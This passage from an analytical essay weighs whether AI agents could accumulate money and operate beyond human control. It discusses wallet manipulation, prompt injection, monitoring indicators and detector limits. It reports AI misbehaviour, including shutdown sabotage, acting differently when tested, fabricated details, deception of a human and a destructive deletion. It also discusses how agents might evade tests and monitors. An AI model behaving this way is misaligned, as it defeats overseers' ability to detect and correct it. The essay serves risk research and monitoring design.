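At 1% per attempt, an agent that faces two serious attempts a month has a monthly risk of about 2%, and one that faces ten has a risk of almost 10%. These estimates probably overstate the risk of any single attempt, because the competitors could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they wanted. They also assume that one success empties the wallet, which a spending cap could prevent. But attackers can keep trying, and in the competition the number of successes rose roughly in line with the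 number of attempts, even against the best-defended models.

### Whether a larger balance draws more attackers

An attack is worth trying if

q × B > c

where q is the chance that it works, B is the agent's balance and c is the cost of trying. If an attempt costs $5 and works one time in a thousand, it pays against any agent with more than $5,000. As the balance grows, less promising and more expensive attacks become worthwhile too.

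The two competitions are a crude test, but their results fit the idea that more money attracts more attacks. The 2025 competition offered $171,800 in prizes and drew almost 2,000 people, who made 1.8 million attempts. The later one offered $40,000 and drew 464 people, who made 272,000 attempts. The larger competition had 4.3 times the prize money, about 4.3 times as many people and 6.6 times as many attempts. However, the competitions also differed in length, publicity and number of models, and two data points can't establish a rule.

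If manipulation attempts rose in proportion to an agent's balance, a larger balance would greatly reduce its chance of avoiding a successful one. An agent with $10,000 and a 2% monthly risk of being successfully manipulated has a 62% chance of getting through two years without it happening. With $100,000 and ten times as many attempts, its monthly risk would be about 18%, and its chance of getting through two years would be less than 1%.

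A richer agent could also afford better protection. With $100,000, it could pay a second model to check every transfer, which an agent with $500 might not be able to afford. Even poor agents face some risk, because some attackers don't choose their targets. Sending the same malicious message to a million agents costs little more than sending it to one. Attackers can respond to a balance only if they know about it, and a large one probably does draw them when people know that an agent controls it. Everyone could see Freysa's prize and Lobstar Wilde's coins because publicity was part of both projects.

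### An agent that keeps to itself

The best reply on behalf of accumulation scenarios is that a covert agent wouldn't run a snack shop for 70 journalists or answer strangers on X. It could hide its wallets and divide its money among them. It also wouldn't need to be perfect, because human firms lose money to fraud and survive.

Claudius, Freysa and Grok all lost money because anyone could talk to them, so an agent that talked to no one would avoid some of these losses. But attackers can also manipulate an agent indirectly, by hiding instructions in the web pages, emails and files it reads. Nguyen and colleagues planted instructions like these in file names, program output and similar places, and without added defences the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average. An agent has to read what its customers send when it earns money and what sellers offer when it spends it. An agent that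 steals from smart contracts needs less contact with people, although a contract's owner could hide instructions in the code.

Staying silent also doesn't prevent mistakes. Lobstar Wilde lost its coins because of a crash and a misread balance, and it would have lost them just as easily if it had been sending them to a supplier.

Splitting money among several wallets makes an agent less likely to lose everything, but it doesn't reduce average losses unless smaller wallets also attract fewer thieves. Suppose an agent divides its savings equally among ten wallets, each with an independent 10% monthly chance of being emptied. After two years, the chance that at least one wallet survives is 56%, compared with 8% for a single wallet. On average, however, the agent keeps only 8% of its money in either case.

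The wallets might not be independent either. If one agent controls all ten, one false belief could lead it to empty them all. Giving each wallet to a separate copy of the agent would avoid that, but every copy would have the same weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who fooled one copy could try the same message on the rest.

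Like a human firm, an agent would have to keep its losses below its surplus. Firms manage this partly with help that a rogue agent would lack, including courts, insurance and banks that reverse payments. They also have staff who notice when something is odd, as an Andon Labs employee did with Sarah and an Anthropic employee did with the onions. If an agent had a 10% risk of losing everything each month, its money would have to grow by 11% in every month it survived to keep its expected balance from shrinking. At a 2% risk, growth of about 2% a month would be enough, which a well-defended agent with a profitable business could plausibly manage. No shop or trader in the record has shown both the defences and the profits.

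## What the record can show, and which observations would show the gap closing

The record contains no agent with both good defences and good profits. This supports the argument from failure only if premise F3 is true, meaning that the record would include a capable agent if one were close. Testing premise P2, that the shortfall is one of degree and is shrinking, requires cases that are comparable from year to year. The record is a poor sample for both purposes because it contains only cases that somebody chose to run and somebody chose to publicise.

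### How a case gets into the record

Nearly every agent in the record had a sponsor, such as Fall or Andon Labs, who was willing to be named and tried to keep it within the law. These cases test whether agents can make money by trading honestly and openly. They provide much less evidence about agents that send spam or use stolen cards, because no reputable company would release such an agent as an experiment.

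Sponsors who want attention also choose businesses that are fun to watch. An agent that tidies spreadsheets for small firms would pay no rent and might do better than a gift shop, but few reporters would cover it. The attention then affects the result. Journalists competed to cheat the newsroom vending machine, and strangers sent coins to Truth Terminal because it was famous. Fewer people would have tried to cheat an obscure agent, and strangers would not have sent it coins.

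Many cases also used outdated models. Anthropic started the newsroom machine on Sonnet 3.7 when Sonnet 4.5 already existed. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a shop has to run for about a year before anyone can judge the result, and by then the model it started with is a year old.

Some successes probably go unreported. Suppose someone's agent clears $20 a day by writing product descriptions. The owner would gain little by announcing this and might attract competitors. An owner whose agent earned the money illegally would have an even better reason to keep quiet. Lucky results, by contrast, make good posts. If 1,000 people run blogging agents that usually lose money, and 1% of them have a lucky week, ten people have a success to post about. Benavides's $200 week may have been typical for his agent, or it may have been a lucky week.

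Larger collections of incidents also miss those that nobody notices or reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that collects reports of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory has recorded more than 1,600 incidents this year, mostly from software developers posting on X. The observatory thinks its figures are too low because someone has to notice an incident, realise that it matters and post about it. If an agent skimmed money from an account nobody checked, the theft would not appear in the figures.

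The number of reports is rising quickly. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts July's total at over 300, nearly double June's. The observatory's founding study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), looked for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. According to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), the study found 698 credible incidents in more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts, with 4.9 times as many in March 2026 as in October 2025.

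That increase could come from worse behavior by AI systems, wider use of agents, or users posting about problems more often. If the use of agents tripled over those months and users became 60% more likely to post about problems, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in how any agent behaved.

Incident counts also depend on how hard people look. AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries between February and April, but some describe older events that an editor found by searching news sources from the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe. So a rising number of incidents can't establish P2. Showing that the shortfall is shrinking requires repeating the same test with new models, as AISI did with its replication tasks.

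### What silence rules out

F3 is more plausible for some scenarios than for others. Suppose that N agents are secretly supporting themselves, and that each has a probability d of coming to public attention within a year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that the public hears about none of them is

(1 − d)ᴺ

If each agent has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance of hearing about none of them is 60% for ten agents, 8% for fifty and less than 1% for a hundred. Ånestrand's story has 100,000 agents. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 1 in 22,000.

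The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against a large population of rogue agents but poor evidence against a handful. For a single AI with $17.5 million to spend, the strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, because it is only one agent but has to deal with many suppliers, any of whom might become suspicious.

Real discoveries wouldn't be fully independent. Copies that hide in the same way might all escape notice, or an investigator who found one might learn how to find the rest. The 5% is also a guess, and for some agents it is probably far too high. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that an agent running a downloaded model on its owner's hardware leaves almost no traces visible to outsiders. In June 2026 they knew of no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control, the kind they wanted to detect. In July 2026, AISI discovered its agents' unauthorised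 actions because it was running the test itself.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Even a complete record would leave P3 unsettled, because most of the cases test what an agent can do when someone asks. To learn an agent's tendencies, we would have to see what it does when it has another task and an opportunity to make money. The shops don't test this because their sponsors told the agents to make a profit.

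Small changes in the set-up of a test of tendency can change the result, so a single version of the test could mislead. In an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down in 79 of 100 trials. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the sabotage in follow-up tests but did not eliminate it for some models.

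Shaffer Shane and colleagues object that tests of scheming may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use, which is one reason they collect reports from users. Tests may also miss behaviour that does occur in real use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. An agent might leave a wallet alone only because it has recognised that the wallet is part of a test.

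Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none. When something happens zero times in n independent trials, a rough upper limit on its true rate, with 95% confidence, is

3 / n

For 2,700 trials this is about 0.11%, or one in 900. If a similar search for agents taking money also found none, the true rate could still be one in 10,000. At that rate, a company whose agents handled a million tasks a day would have 100 incidents a day. The search would also miss intentions that an agent never wrote down, since AISI's method relied on reading the models' written reasoning.

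A few observations from real use are more informative. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to develop and publish an iPhone app. It did so for about $1,000. Partway through, without prompting, it reorganised its work and cut its operating costs to a tenth. In a separate instance, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and they found out only when they read the logs. An agent with bills to pay would benefit from doing both, though neither action gave this agent money of its own.

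*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a test of whether agents copy themselves when repeatedly threatened with termination. The threats give the agent a reason to act, which ordinary ability tests don't.

If agents start trying to divert money before they are good at it, they will make clumsy attempts that people notice. The ROME agent, which reportedly mined cryptocurrency on its developer's processors, may be an early example. If agents become good at it before they start trying, there may be no clumsy attempts, and the first agent that tries could succeed.

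### How far one observation should move the odds

Evidence discriminates between two hypotheses if it is much more likely under one than the other. Let "near" mean that within two years somebody could launch an agent able to support itself without a sponsor, and let "far" mean that nobody could. When someone observes an event E, the odds change like this:

odds of near after E = odds before × P(E | near) / P(E | far)

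P(E | near) is the probability of seeing E if capable agents are near, and P(E | far) is its probability if they are far. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose a sponsored shop loses money with probability 0.6 if capable agents are near and 0.9 if they are far. A loss is likely either way, because shops often fail and a company may use an old model. A loss multiplies the odds of "far" by 1.5. Someone who starts with a 20% probability that agents are near (odds of 1 to 4) should lower it to about 14% after seeing a loss.

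Now suppose the public sees an agent survive for six months without a sponsor, and that the probability of seeing this is 0.2 if capable agents are near and 0.01 if they are far. The observation multiplies the odds of "near" by 20, so the person who started at 20% should now be at 83%.

It would take eight failed shops to outweigh that one survivor, because 1.5 to the eighth power is about 26, while 1.5 to the seventh is only about 17. Eight is enough only if the failures are independent. Andon Market and the Stockholm café belong to the same company and have the same memory problems, so together they count as less than two independent failures.

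Not seeing a survivor is weak evidence that agents are far. The probability of seeing none is 0.8 if agents are near and 0.99 if they are far, so it lowers the person's estimate that they are near only from 20% to 17%. This is roughly the situation now, so F3 can't support much confidence that the danger is remote.

Reports of a surviving agent are weaker evidence if some of them are false. Suppose that when no agent has survived, there is a 5% chance that a convincing false story of survival circulates. The probability of hearing a survival story, true or false, is then 24% if agents are near and about 6% if they are far. The ratio falls from 20 to about 4, and the person who started at 20% should rise to only 50%. Such false stories do circulate, as the viral claim about Sami showed, so an audit of the survivor could matter nearly as much as the survival.

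### Five observations worth waiting for

The table gives one observation for each of the five measures, starting with the one that would best show whether the gap is closing. The thresholds are judgement calls, and longer periods or larger sums might also be reasonable.

| Measure | What people would see | Threshold | Who could see it | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | An agent keeps running after its sponsor publicly withdraws | Six months, with at least one lost host replaced and spending more than double all the money anyone gave it | The former sponsor, hosting companies, an outside auditor | A hidden helper, prepaid bills |
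| Independence | An agent with some other task moves money out of its custodian's reach without anyone telling it to | Two unrelated cases in which the agent then spends the money on its own operation | Developers, evaluators, crypto exchanges | Prompt injection, a thief using the agent's account, a made-up wallet address |
| Scale | An agent that nobody has heard of compounds its money | Four doublings, from $10,000 to $160,000, with no gifts and no single trade supplying over a tenth of the gain | Exchanges, blockchain analysts, an auditor | Luck, or trades that the owner chose |
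| Earning | An agent makes a net surplus | Twelve months, counting models at list price and all human help at market wages | Accountants who can see the sponsor's books | Unpaid supervision, customers who come for the novelty |
| Robustness | An agent keeps its balance under open attack | A year with $100,000 at stake, losing less than 5% while it buys from real suppliers | The organisers, blockchain analysts | A spending cap set by the owner, an agent that refuses almost every payment |

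Survival after a documented withdrawal of support comes first because it would be so hard to explain if capable agents were far off. It applies the removal test and also requires the agent to earn money, keep it and find a new host. OpenLife could run the experiment cheaply by announcing a date on which the $15 allowance stops, publishing every gift the agents have received, and having its staff stop repairing things. The researchers could keep an emergency shutdown, which would hardly affect the result as long as they didn't use it or help the agents.

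Unprompted diversion of funds would be the best evidence for P3, since the agent would be supplying its own reason to accumulate. A single strange transfer wouldn't be enough. Truth Terminal and Claudius both made up payment details, and on a blockchain, a payment to a made-up address could look the same as a payment to a secret wallet. The transfer out of Grok's wallet would have looked unprompted to anyone who hadn't seen the message in Morse code. The threshold therefore requires the agent to spend the money on itself afterwards. It couldn't spend money sent to a made-up address, and a thief would have no reason to spend stolen money on the agent.

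Seeing an agent compound its money would matter most for scenarios in which an agent uses money to gain power. A large theft by an agent without a sponsor would be equally important. But a record of compounding can easily be luck. An agent that makes four double-or-nothing bets at fair odds has a one in 16 chance of winning them all. If 1,000 people each launched such an agent, about 62 agents would meet the threshold for doublings, and owners would be more likely to post about these than about the failures. Limiting how much of the gain can come from one trade would rule out these winners. Having owners register their agents with an auditor before starting would also put the failures on record.

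A year's surplus would be weaker evidence because a company might build a profitable agent and still control it completely. Claudius's steady weekly profits in Anthropic's offices were already a step toward such an agent. A proper surplus would refute the claim in F1 that agents have earned little, but it wouldn't show that an agent could escape custody. It would also be hard to verify from outside. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive tests measure an agent's revenue and costs together, and they call for some.

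The last observation would be an agent that survives open attack. Banks and shops want payment agents that can't be cheated, so developers will probably build some whether or not self-funding agents are near. The organisers of such a test would have to make the agent pay real bills, since an agent can protect its balance by never spending anything.

Several of these observations in one agent would be much stronger evidence than the same observations spread over several agents. So far they have been spread out, with Truth Terminal having the money, Claudius making steady profits, and OpenLife's agents coming closest to operating without assigned work. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) examines the broader question of which combination of properties would indicate that a system is approaching loss of control and not just failing in one test setting.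 It breaks three broad factors into 13 indicators that researchers can assess together.

### Numbers that will probably rise either way

The number of wallets that belong to agents, the total of agent payments and the prices of AI-themed coins are very weak evidence of how near capable agents are, because all three can be high either way. People who follow this subject often track them.

Wallets cost almost nothing to create, so one person with a simple program could make a million empty ones in an afternoon. Payment volume requires real money, but not much. If two agents pass the same dollar between them 1,000 times, they generate $1,000 of payments and no surplus, and they lose a little in fees. Most genuine payment volume will come from people who let an agent use a saved card, which they can cancel. Allen and colleagues complain that supporters of cryptocurrency have so far shown only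 that agents can pay with it, and they ask for measurements of whether it works better than ordinary payment systems.

Token prices depend on what buyers expect other buyers to do. GOAT's price soared and then collapsed even though Truth Terminal could not sign transactions.

Counts of financial software have a similar weakness. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let agents use financial tools, and found that those released between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let agents take actions such as transferring assets, not just read data. This is good evidence that developers want agents to handle money. But AISI didn't check whether the connectors did what their publishers claimed, and a connector with no users would count as much as a popular one.

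Round-the-clock activity is another poor sign. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 traces that a monitor might look for, and they rate only one, continuous activity at a pace no human could match, as having low value, because it is so easy to mimic. Plenty of ordinary software also runs continuously.

### Who could be watching

Several groups have proposed ways to monitor for loss of control, and some of these would pick up the observations in the table. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. They distinguish an indicator (something to watch for) from an indication (evidence that it is happening).

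One of their seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition, in which an AI gains access, permissions or human help that nobody has authorised. They expect it to show up as odd network connections or requests for permission. The other six are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, pursuing the wrong goal competently, and gradual drift in behaviour. Their warning levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (people can no longer correct the systems), and a case in which three or more indicators converge is level 4.

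Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state that all seven indicators have already appeared somewhere, but they classify none of the 11 kinds of documented behaviour they describe as unauthorised resource acquisition. A few come close, such as models copying themselves to other servers in experiments. In one of their examples, GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight, but they classify this as deception. So in February 2026, unauthorised resource acquisition, the indicator closest to the accumulation scenario, had the thinnest evidence. AISI's incident in July would probably qualify, since the agents gathered accounts and other people's trust without permission.

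Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and concluded that outsiders could detect some out-of-control AI systems from public information. Their more dramatic threat model is an agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources, at one point by reporting software flaws to companies that pay rewards for them. They suggest looking for strange activity in crypto wallets, unusual computing bills and unexpected connections between servers. The sign their experts trusted most was traffic to the companies that run the strongest models. There are only a few such companies, and an agent that relies on one of their models has to contact that company whenever it needs to reason.

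One agent's traffic is hard to pick out from everyone else's. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce five million tokens of output a day, costing about $75, or roughly $27,000 a year. Many legitimate businesses spend that much.

Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has a million automated accounts, ten of which belong to rogue agents. If its detector catches 90% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other accounts, it will flag nine rogue agents and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. Investigators could narrow the list with other information, such as which flagged customers pay in cryptocurrency and have never passed an identity check. But the cloud company, the model company and the crypto exchange each hold a different part of that information. Bollinger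 and colleagues found no institution that combines this evidence to look for AI systems out of control, and they recommend data-sharing arrangements and funding from outside the AI industry.

Qu and colleagues also propose that cloud companies watch for unusual patterns of software renting computers by itself. To slow such agents down, they suggest extra costs for fully automated customers and checks for a human at sensitive points. The checks may not stop an agent that has human help, which viewers gave to agents in the AI Village.

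Companies could also start with their own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that a company believes it has shut down but that are still running and using resources. A company can look for these by comparing its list of active agents with its bills. Its controls no longer reach agents that have copied themselves onto other people's machines, so the paper puts rogue replication at the edge of what companies that deploy agents can handle.

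### Whether a warning would come in time

Some of the best observations in the table take six months or a year to complete, which may be too slow. A population of agents that doubles every two weeks, as in the earlier arithmetic, would double 13 times in six months and grow about 8,000-fold. If people waited for one agent to meet the persistence threshold before worrying about copies, they could be dealing with thousands by the time they were sure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that by warning level 4 of their own scheme, the systems may already be in use at scale, and AI may act faster than people can respond.

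The best reply is to produce the evidence on purpose, by withdrawing the sponsor from a few contained agents. This could show that agents can survive without a sponsor before anyone releases one without containment. Even a partial result, such as an agent that replaced one lost host by itself or covered one month of its costs from its own earnings, would justify a closer look long before six months were up.

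A late warning is still better than none if people can act on it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, grades scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. A hundred self-funding agents that all rent from one company would be easy to interrupt, so discovering them late might not matter much. Discovering an AI late might be nearly useless if it had already spread across stolen computers.

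An agent could also avoid showing the signs people are watching for. If it recognised a planned withdrawal as a test, it might fail deliberately or leave other people's money alone until the test was over. A clean result would then be almost as likely with dangerous agents as with harmless ones, so it would be weak evidence of safety. The table is more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out, because an agent has little to gain by pretending to be more dangerous than it is.

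The most serious objection is that an AI may be able to take control without using money, as in takeovers that start inside a company. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists the properties that matter most in published threat models, including the ability to plan and act autonomously, self-preservation, and awareness of one's own situation, and an agent could have all of these without holding any money.

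The same point appears in Bollinger and colleagues' second threat model. An organisation gives an AI legitimate control of something important, such as military supplies, and the AI gradually stops doing what people intended while its explanations continue to satisfy them. Bollinger and colleagues think current systems already have the abilities this requires. They cite an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. The agent did this with access the company had already given it and needed no money.

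The table can still apply inside a company if the AI takes more resources than its owner gave it, and the second row could cover computing power or passwords as well as money. For an AI that already has everything it needs, the table doesn't work, and Bollinger and colleagues suggest quite different signs, such as an organisation's purchases shifting towards fewer suppliers or its staff checking the AI's work less and less.
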